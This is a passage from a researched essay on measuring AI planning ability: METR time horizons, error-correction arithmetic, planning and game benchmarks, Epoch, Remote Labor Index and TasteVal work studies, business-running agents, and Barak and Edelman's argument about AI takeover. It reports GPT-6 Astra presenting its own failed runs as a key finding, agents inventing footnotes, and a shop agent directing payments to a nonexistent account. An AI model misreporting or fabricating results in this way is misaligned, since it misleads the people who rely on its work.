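Models soon exceeded the range of the new test as well. In May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

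METR published a further revision on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence about AI's capacity to speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, taken from the news site The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 110 days. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse.

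*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two forecasts to compare with these results. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed it would be over 100. A working week is about 40 hours, which is high for the January forecast and low for the March one, though the tasks had changed by November.

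### How much the numbers can bear

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the original tasks, points out that during 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks. Many of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises with public descriptions. A company that trained heavily on such work, for whatever reason, would raise its score without necessarily improving at anything else. The essay also suggests that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the choice of curve.

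The complaint about the curve turned out to be wrong. A METR employee replied in the comments with a different curve and still got an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter noted that, as a result, a five-point gain in the share of tasks passed, from 70% for GPT-5 to 75% for Opus 4.5, became roughly a doubling of the horizon. Whether that gain should count as a doubling depends on how well human working time measures difficulty for an AI.

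The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs to test the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data and found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set of software tasks.

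METR's own audit found several further sources of error:

- **Human times.** About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are probably overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.
- **The curve.** Reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.
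- **Public tasks.** Without the 15% or so of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.
- **The selection of tasks.** This often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and the audit treats it as the most important uncertainty.

Errors of this size would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to give a model a ten-hour job. They matter less for a forecast. If the true horizon is half the published figure, the trend runs only one doubling later, which is three or four months at the recent pace.

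### Extrapolating to a year of work

A 2,000-hour project takes one person about a year. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂(125) ≈ 7

If the horizon doubles every 105 days, close to the pace reported in November, seven doublings take two years. Counting from May 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours in about May 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, this would take 3.7 years, until early 2030. The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon changes the faster forecast by only a few months. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 2.3 years if the starting horizon is 8.5 hours and 1.5 years if it is 55 hours. Starting from a 40-hour week in November, with a doubling time of 110 days, also gives mid-2028.

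This arithmetic assumes that the pace continues. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 110 days, the same as the November figure, so growth had not slowed by then. The pace could also increase if AI speeds up its own development, a possibility that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines at one company.

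The forecast is also for only a 50% success rate on year-long projects. With the slope used above, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so reaching 80% success on those projects would take another 3.3 doublings. That adds about a year at the faster pace and 1.8 years at the slower one.

A more basic problem is that nobody has a set of 2,000-hour tasks to test models on. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length as it does up to 30 hours. If there is another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, models could get through it in a few months, but the trend could stall at a range where difficulty rises steeply.

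Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and companies routinely break multi-year projects into milestones for different teams. In the extreme case, described in the Planned Obsolescence version of the essay, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

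The doctor's planning for the clinic might take only a few hundred hours of work, but those hours are spread over two or three years because the doctor has to wait for the council, the builders and the patients. A time horizon counts the hours of work but not the waiting. A model could therefore reach a 2,000-hour horizon on software that it writes and tests within days, without anyone knowing whether it can revise a plan sensibly when the first useful news comes after a year.

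### Messier tasks and other fields

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The people who set the task lengths had little background on each task, so an eight-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer eight hours. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, which often involves other people and has no automatic scoring. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and in a later one, their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

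METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is ten doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate, it trails by 2.9 years at 105 days per doubling, or 5.4 years at 196 days. That delay is short for a policy meant to last decades, but the calculation applies only to fields where the trend exists.

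Time horizon works poorly as a measure in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which the time humans needed for video-understanding tasks had little correlation with AI success, and another group's similar result for a wide range of economic tasks. If longer tasks are not reliably harder for the AI, its time horizon has little meaning, and nobody can use it to predict when the AI will manage a year-long plan.

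### What happens to errors over a long run

The usual explanation for why longer tasks are harder is that errors accumulate. If errors are independent and never corrected, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

People also make mistakes during long projects, but they notice many of them and put them right. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and c the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do harm. Then

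chance of completing n steps = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

With an error rate of 1%, repairs make an enormous difference:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. Leaving about 1/125 as many errors unrepaired would therefore be enough for seven doublings of the time horizon. Any mixture of fewer mistakes and better checking could achieve this, so the agent wouldn't have to be one that almost never errs.

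Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent repairs 90% of its errors but also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps by trying to fix them. These new errors lower its chance of completing 100 steps from 90% to 55%. This matters in practice because models are often poor judges of their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without an external check. A programming agent can get such a check by running its code and reading the error message, but the doctor seldom gets feedback that clear.

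The results on METR's tasks also contradict the assumption of independent errors. If success depended only on task length and luck, all of a model's attempts at the same task would have the same result about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did 83% of the time. A model tends to either have or lack the ability a task needs, so trying again helps less than it would if errors were independent.

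Success also doesn't fall with task length as a constant error rate predicts. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant rate would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. The fitted figure for Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, and even the alternative curves that give the highest figures only about double it. The model fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant rate implies. The 37% calculation illustrates well why long plans need checking, but it doesn't set a limit on how long a task AI can complete.

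### Where long runs break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on progressively longer versions of the same tasks and recorded when they began to fail. The study covered more than 3,100 runs by agents using models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates fell gradually at first, then sharply. They collapsed after very small extensions on web tasks, but later on database and operating-system tasks.

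A language model sorted the failures into seven types, such as misreading an instruction, making a false assumption and building on an earlier mistake. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its labels agreed closely with a human expert's. Bad planning, especially dividing the task poorly, and failures of memory were among the main causes. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, while tidying up, the agent proposes deleting an index there. The instruction is still in the model's available text but no longer affects what it does.

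Some of the collapse may come from having to succeed at several tasks in a row. Wang and colleagues lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining independent tasks together, which METR would not count as one long task. An agent that succeeds at 70% of single tasks will complete three in a row only 34% of the time, even if it plans no worse. The tests also used models from 2025, so they are better evidence of the ways long runs fail than of how long a run the agents of December 2026 can manage.

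Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Much of that can come from the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts failed steps. Chen and colleagues find that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness. A developer's claim that a model cannot sustain a long plan therefore holds only for the harness the developer tested.

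The survey also explains why it is hard to train models to carry out long plans. A single pass or fail gives a fair idea of what went wrong in a three-step task but almost none in a 3,000-step task, so developers have begun to reward progress at intermediate steps. This requires a way to recognize progress. In software, more passing tests is a reasonable sign, but a clinic that is losing money in its first year may be failing or on course.

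### Language models against planning programs

METR's tasks mix planning with programming knowledge. The International Planning Competition, in which specialised programs compete at finding plans, comes closer to testing planning alone. Each problem includes the starting situation, the goal and the exact effects of every possible action. In a simple case, a truck in Paris must deliver a package to London, and a valid plan lists the loading, driving and unloading in a workable order.

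For several years, researchers used problems like this to argue that language models cannot plan. Early models failed even at small puzzles about stacking blocks. Neither prompting them to reason step by step nor training them further changed this. The puzzles in one widely used test from that period had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 moves or fewer.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) repeated the comparison with much harder problems, some with up to 477 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues created 45 new problems in each of eight fields, including logistics, lifts and box-pushing puzzles, so that models could not have memorised the answers. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The specialised planners had 30 minutes per problem on modest hardware. In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues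 replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that models could not take hints from words like "drive" or "truck". This does not affect the specialised planners, which ignore what names mean.

| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
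| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can therefore plan in this kind of problem, contrary to the old claim that they cannot plan at all. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. An agent that was 99% reliable per step and made no corrections would have almost no chance of producing such a plan, so GPT-5 was either far more reliable than that or corrected its mistakes before answering.

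The drop after scrambling shows that models use the meaning of words, though the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, relied on it least. Recognising familiar puzzles can't be the main reason for its success. It often recognised a puzzle from its structure alone, which might have helped, but it did so in only four of the eight fields. After scrambling, it solved seven fewer problems in those four fields and seven fewer in the other four.

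Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead was uneven. On problems about coordinating rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the specialised planners. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however wasteful, and specialised planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

The study removes one objection to the length premise by showing that language models can keep hundreds of dependent steps in order when someone has written down exactly what each step does. They could also hand such problems to a specialised planner, as the doctor might use scheduling software. Another objection remains, because no one can write down exactly what will happen when the doctor hires a particular nurse or lowers her fees, and a plan that is valid on paper may fail at the second step.

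### A long game with surprises

The video game *Slay the Spire* adds some of that uncertainty. A player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights without knowing which cards or enemies will come next, and an early choice can decide a much later fight. Epoch AI's version of the test also requires the model to play by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models could barely win at the basic difficulty at first, but six months later were winning more than 90% of runs. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting, where GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest setting.

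The original game is nearly a decade old, so models' training data may include a great deal of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for the best people. This suggests that its skill was not all recalled advice. Its score was higher than on the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher score does not mean that Astra played better.

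Planning in *Slay the Spire* is far easier than planning the opening of a clinic, because the game has fixed rules, a clear win and unlimited fresh starts. Yet in October 2026, the same month that OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, the leading models planned much worse in the game than the best people. Some of the gap may come from trouble reading and clicking the screen, and at the recent rate of improvement it could close quickly. Until it closes, the gap is a counterexample to the idea that a model able to prove what no mathematician could must also plan ahead better than people.

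## Judging AI on open-ended real work

A run of *Slay the Spire* ends in a clear win or loss, but most paid work doesn't. An employer has to read a report and decide whether it is good enough, and another employer might disagree. This kind of work tests the breadth premise more directly than games do, because part of each task is deciding what a good result would be. But such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have run few of them.

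### Why benchmark scores run ahead of useful work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped build, consists of realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy. Shortly after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI's effect on the economy was still muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that, since companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. But there are also reasons to expect benchmark scores to overstate what a model can do at work.

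Researchers want to rerun a benchmark on every new model, preferably with a program that marks the answers, so they choose tasks with results that are easy to grade. A benchmark about the doctor's clinic would probably include the licence application and leave out the choice between a general practice and a maternity service. Even experts find open-ended work hard to grade consistently. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals and took care to find cases on which people agree. It still estimates that other researchers would agree with the resulting answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

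Benchmark designers also supply the context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a set of freelance tasks whose reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete. APEX-Agents, a benchmark written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, provides more realistic context by mixing the useful files with many irrelevant ones. But the doctor is given no files, so she has to think of asking whether the council is about to cancel the bus that most of her patients would take.

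Finally, developers can train a model on tasks like those in the test. In the extreme case, called "benchmaxxing", a developer pursues high scores while the abilities they are meant to measure lag behind. However, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives evidence that training on similar tasks does not fully explain rising scores. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild large software packages almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear how far this flexibility extends to work that is hard to check.

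### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI agents on three tasks from Epoch's own work: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article into two publishing systems. They failed all three. The copying takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. One agent struggled to get the text out of a Google document, while another transferred the text but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance or less of managing each task by the end of the year.

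In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger trial in October. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch then graded the results against criteria it would expect an employee's work to meet.

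Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of those points on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. For example, an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart, while Fable, given the same task and many examples of Epoch's graphic style, made one so crowded that readers would struggle to find the message.

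GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It let each model use too few tokens, or small chunks of text, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The doctor would make the same mistake if she forgot to connect the clinic's telephone and concluded that nobody in town wanted an appointment. Any plan based on that conclusion would be wrong, however carefully she carried it out.

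Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. A simple calculation shows how a model can meet most of the points and still produce almost nothing usable. Suppose an employer checks ten points and accepts only work that meets all of them. If a model meets each point with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of acceptance = p^10

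| Average share of points met | Chance that the work is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real faults tend to occur together, so the true chances would be higher than these. The pattern still matters to forecasters, because the share of acceptable work can stay near zero while quality improves steadily, and then rise quickly.

Hong reported a second round in November, again with six models and hand grading. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's general capability index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a weakness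 that is especially bad for long plans.

These studies are demanding in some ways. A new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. Epoch also compared the models with what it expects of its staff, not with the first attempts of new recruits, some of whom might also fall short. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that AI already does well makes progress look slower. If eleven equally weighted tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise the average to 68%.

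### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a much broader basis for judging real work than one research organisation's house style. Its projects include architecture, animation, audio, jewellery design and web applications. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

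The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8%, about 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best rate had been 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier. Scale AI found that 35.7% of early agents' failed submissions included incomplete or malformed work, such as truncated videos and empty folders. Fable's failures were subtler. Its engagement ring design looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional.

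The agents had generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the brief, and sent them back for changes until it approved them or the money ran out. This improved the results, which suggests that developers can partly make up for a model's poor judgment of its own work.

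The index also shows what can happen when a program replaces the human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of people, about 3%. On newer models it was far too lenient:

| Model | Acceptable to people | Acceptable to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

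In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D project and look around, which is the kind of computer use agents are still worst at. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for following trends, but its scores credited them with two or three times as much acceptable work as they produced.

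Success rates on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. The models finished some hours-long art and coding jobs in minutes, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A time horizon is therefore the wrong way to summarize their performance on this mix of work.

The RLI gives the breadth premise mixed support. A single model produced professional work on some projects but failed at about five in six. However, the best score had risen sixfold in less than a year. The projects are also single commissions. In a bathroom redesign, for example, the client has already decided that the room needs redesigning, and nobody follows the agent's plans through to construction.

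### Choosing experiments better than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best evidence on the other side, measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight new problems, such as improving the data for training a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human benchmark. Each person or model could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

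#### What the fixed coding agent held constant

A good programmer might do well at such problems despite having poor ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work into two roles. The Researcher, the person or model under test, described each experiment in words. The Coder, a separate agent, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Researchers therefore gained no advantage from programming quickly or well, and differences in their results came mostly from how they chose and interpreted experiments.

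The arrangement also removed a researcher's usual chance to inspect the code and notice when it does the wrong thing. To test whether this distorted the results, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its score hardly changed, at 0.80 compared with 0.84.

Those scores are compute multipliers. A compute multiplier compares the computing time that the expert and the model need to reach the same result:

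compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives nearly the same multiplier.

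The interval is wide because results varied between problems, often by a factor of ten or more. The average is a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 8 on one problem and 0.5 on another would average √(8 × 0.5) = 2, despite being half as efficient as the expert on the second. A multiplier of 2.3 means that the model reached comparable results with less computing, not that its results were 2.3 times as good.

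#### How far this counts as planning

Choosing experiments clearly fits the definition of planning used here, because the Researcher has to predict what an experiment will show, pick one, and change course when the result comes in. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the predictions separately, by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. A crude forecast is that the next experiment will score the same as the last one. Even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. Models had closed about half the gap between the crude forecast and the best possible one, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Unlike a theorem prover, Opus 5.5 is therefore direct evidence that a model can plan more efficiently than strong experts when outcomes are uncertain.

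The setting still resembles a game in important ways. The goal is a number, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and a failed experiment uses only computing time. In the clinic, the closest equivalent would be shortening the average wait for an appointment by trying different timetables on a computer. *TastyBench* separates "strategic taste", such as picking a problem worth solving, from "tactical taste", such as designing a good experiment. TasteVal measures only the tactical kind. *rTaste* (2026) goes further by giving agents a starting paper and letting them choose what to test.

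To measure how much the clear goal helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, so the Researcher had to work out its own measure of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the scoring method. Still, one would expect a loss of about half if part of the models' advantage depended on having a well-specified task.

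The transcripts also show a weakness like the one behind Astra's false finding. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. People were better at judging whether a result was more than chance variation, even though the best model used its experiments more efficiently overall.

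None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most experts and most of the better model runs combined known methods. Forty hours of computing may be too little to invent a new component, or may make trying too risky.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the harder task of discovering a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. At best, the models achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result is a useful counterweight to TasteVal, but the comparison between models and human researchers favours the humans, because Owen and Bye picked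 a human project that had succeeded. Many human teams looking for a new technique would also achieve little.

Getting better at one kind of research judgment may not make a model better at others. In a discussion of *TASTE*, a researcher behind Anthropic's proposal-ranking test writes that it is unclear how well training on one hard-to-check research benchmark carries over to another, and that models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

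### Agents that run a business

An agent running a business has to choose its own tasks, deal with people and handle the consequences of its earlier decisions. The early trials of such agents date from 2025, so they are not evidence about current models. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, a model ran a vending machine over a long period, finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example after it misread a delivery date and assumed that its goods had arrived.

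In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let employees talk it into discounts and told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. A second phase later that year used newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money, although employees could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals. Some of the improvement came from procedures that people had designed, so the profits did not reflect the model's planning alone.

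In August 2026, Epoch AI described a later, larger version of the test, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Epoch AI expected more tests of this kind, probably as repeated case studies. A café avoids most of the problems with benchmarks, because nobody can write complete instructions for running it and customers judge the result. But its profits also depend on location, rent and weather, and some customers may come only because an AI runs it.

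Separating planning from luck would take many cafés. Suppose that annual profits differ between similar cafés with a standard deviation of $40,000, and that better planning adds $20,000 on average. (Both figures are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 16 × (40,000 / 20,000)² = 64

cafés under AI management and another 64 under human management, all for a year. A simulation can provide that many runs in an afternoon. However, whoever writes it decides how customers, suppliers and rivals behave, and an agent may succeed by exploiting a simplification that no real town shares. The most informative research would probably use both, with simulations to find promising agents and a few real businesses to reveal what the simulations left out.

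Running a business also gives a manager the chance to learn from experience. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model can learn this way by having it play a long, strategically rich board game repeatedly. As of August, models were fairly good at the game from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice. If this carries over to business, an agent might manage its third year no better than its first, while a human manager would by then know the suppliers, the staff and the slow months. Models' ability to learn from experience could also improve suddenly, and a model that learned well on the job could become far more capable after release than any pre-release test had shown.

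People who judge current models favourably often leave this kind of work out. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It explicitly excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, and therefore most jobs. It might cover writing the doctor's business plan, but not winning the trust of the local doctors.

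### How to read a study of real work

Five questions bring out most of what such a study can contribute to an argument for the step.

A model's success is stronger evidence about open-ended tasks when the model had to decide what a good result would be. If the researchers had already reduced the goal to a number, its success supports claims about well-specified tasks.

A model that is given all the relevant context does not have to work out what is missing. Studies should report how much of the context the testers prepared and whether the model could ask questions.

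**How late did feedback come?** When a model gets scores quickly, it can recover from bad ideas by trying others. A study is evidence about the length premise only if the model had to work for a long time before it got feedback on whether its plan was succeeding.

An AI's result means different things depending on whether it was compared with an average freelancer, the best of several experts or an organisation's standard. For the margin premise, it also matters whether the people in the comparison could use AI.

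**Are scores rising?** A failure that has persisted through several generations of models is better evidence of a lasting obstacle than one that shrinks every few months. Scores can be compared across generations only if the tasks and graders stayed the same.

Epoch's studies and TasteVal give almost opposite answers:

| | Epoch's work studies | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Epoch chose the task, but the model had to judge what would make a good chart or a worthwhile experiment | The designers fixed the goal, with an exact score |
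| Context | About what a new employee gets, with the rest left for the model to find | Written instructions, prepared data and internet access |
| Feedback | No human help during a single attempt | A score after each submission, usually within ten minutes |
| Human comparison | The standard for Epoch's employees; on data-centre analysis, also a contractor's level | The best of at least two experts per problem, who could not use AI to design or interpret experiments |
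| Trend | The best Claude score went from 65% in October to 82% in November; the GPT Astra models stayed at 65% | Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled about every three months; final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023 |

These results are compatible, because a model can choose experiments more efficiently than an expert when the score is clear and still misread a pilot study when it has to decide for itself what the results mean. Real plans rarely come with a scoring program, so Epoch's studies deserve more weight as evidence of how well models could plan in the world in late 2026, except where the plan consists mainly of research done on computers, including research that improves AI. TasteVal deserves more weight there.

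TasteVal's experts had an AI programmer but had to think without AI help, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat the same experts working with a similar model. Epoch's standard is closer to what the margin premise requires, because Epoch already uses AI in its daily work. But neither study tests plans that last for months. TasteVal's runs end within five days, and Epoch graded individual pieces of work.

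The trends are harder to interpret. TasteVal's efficiency measure is rising about five times as fast as its measure of final quality, so a forecast depends heavily on which one matters for the plan in question. The rise in Claude's score at Epoch covers only two rounds, and it reliably measures progress only if the tasks were equally hard and the grading equally strict in both.

Even a perfect score would not show that AI can do the whole job, because the job may involve work the score doesn't cover. Ho expected the bottleneck in his own work to move as AI took over parts of it. For example, Epoch used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become following the conversation and asking the right thing next. People often don't notice these bottlenecks until they reach them, so a list of the tasks in a job today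 will tend to make full automation look closer than it is.

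## Estimating what better planning can achieve in an unpredictable world

An AI that could do a whole job might still gain little by doing it brilliantly if events are too unpredictable for anyone's plans to matter much. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that long-term strategy is roughly like this. Their essay is a demanding test for the step because they grant the breadth premise and much of the length premise. For the sake of argument, they accept a single AI that far outperforms every living human across many fields, and they accept that some AI will be able to make plans lasting years. They deny that such a system would have a decisive edge over people with their own AI tools, so the dispute is about the margin and payoff premises.

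### The all-AI firm and the human chief executive

According to Barak and Edelman, AI can take control from humanity only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a company or country that used only short-term AI would fall badly behind. By their definition, a long-term goal needs planning comparable to taking over the world in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Raising a company's value over the next decade qualifies, but winning a chess game or designing a cheap bridge doesn't, because someone can judge the result on its own merits.

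They direct most of their argument at the second hypothesis. A dangerous AI would face future humans with AI programmers, security tools and scientific assistants. If short-term AI is nearly as useful as long-term AI, people can get most of the benefit and still set the strategy themselves.

Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human can follow that reasoning and check the market share some months later. The AI chief executive's special advantage would have to come from strategies that nobody can explain so briefly. Barak and Edelman compare these strategies to a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would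 have to trust the AI blindly, and the strategy would work only if the firm followed it to the end.

Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. They claim only that the AI would not dominate a human chief executive as chess programs dominate human players, not that it would be worse at the job.

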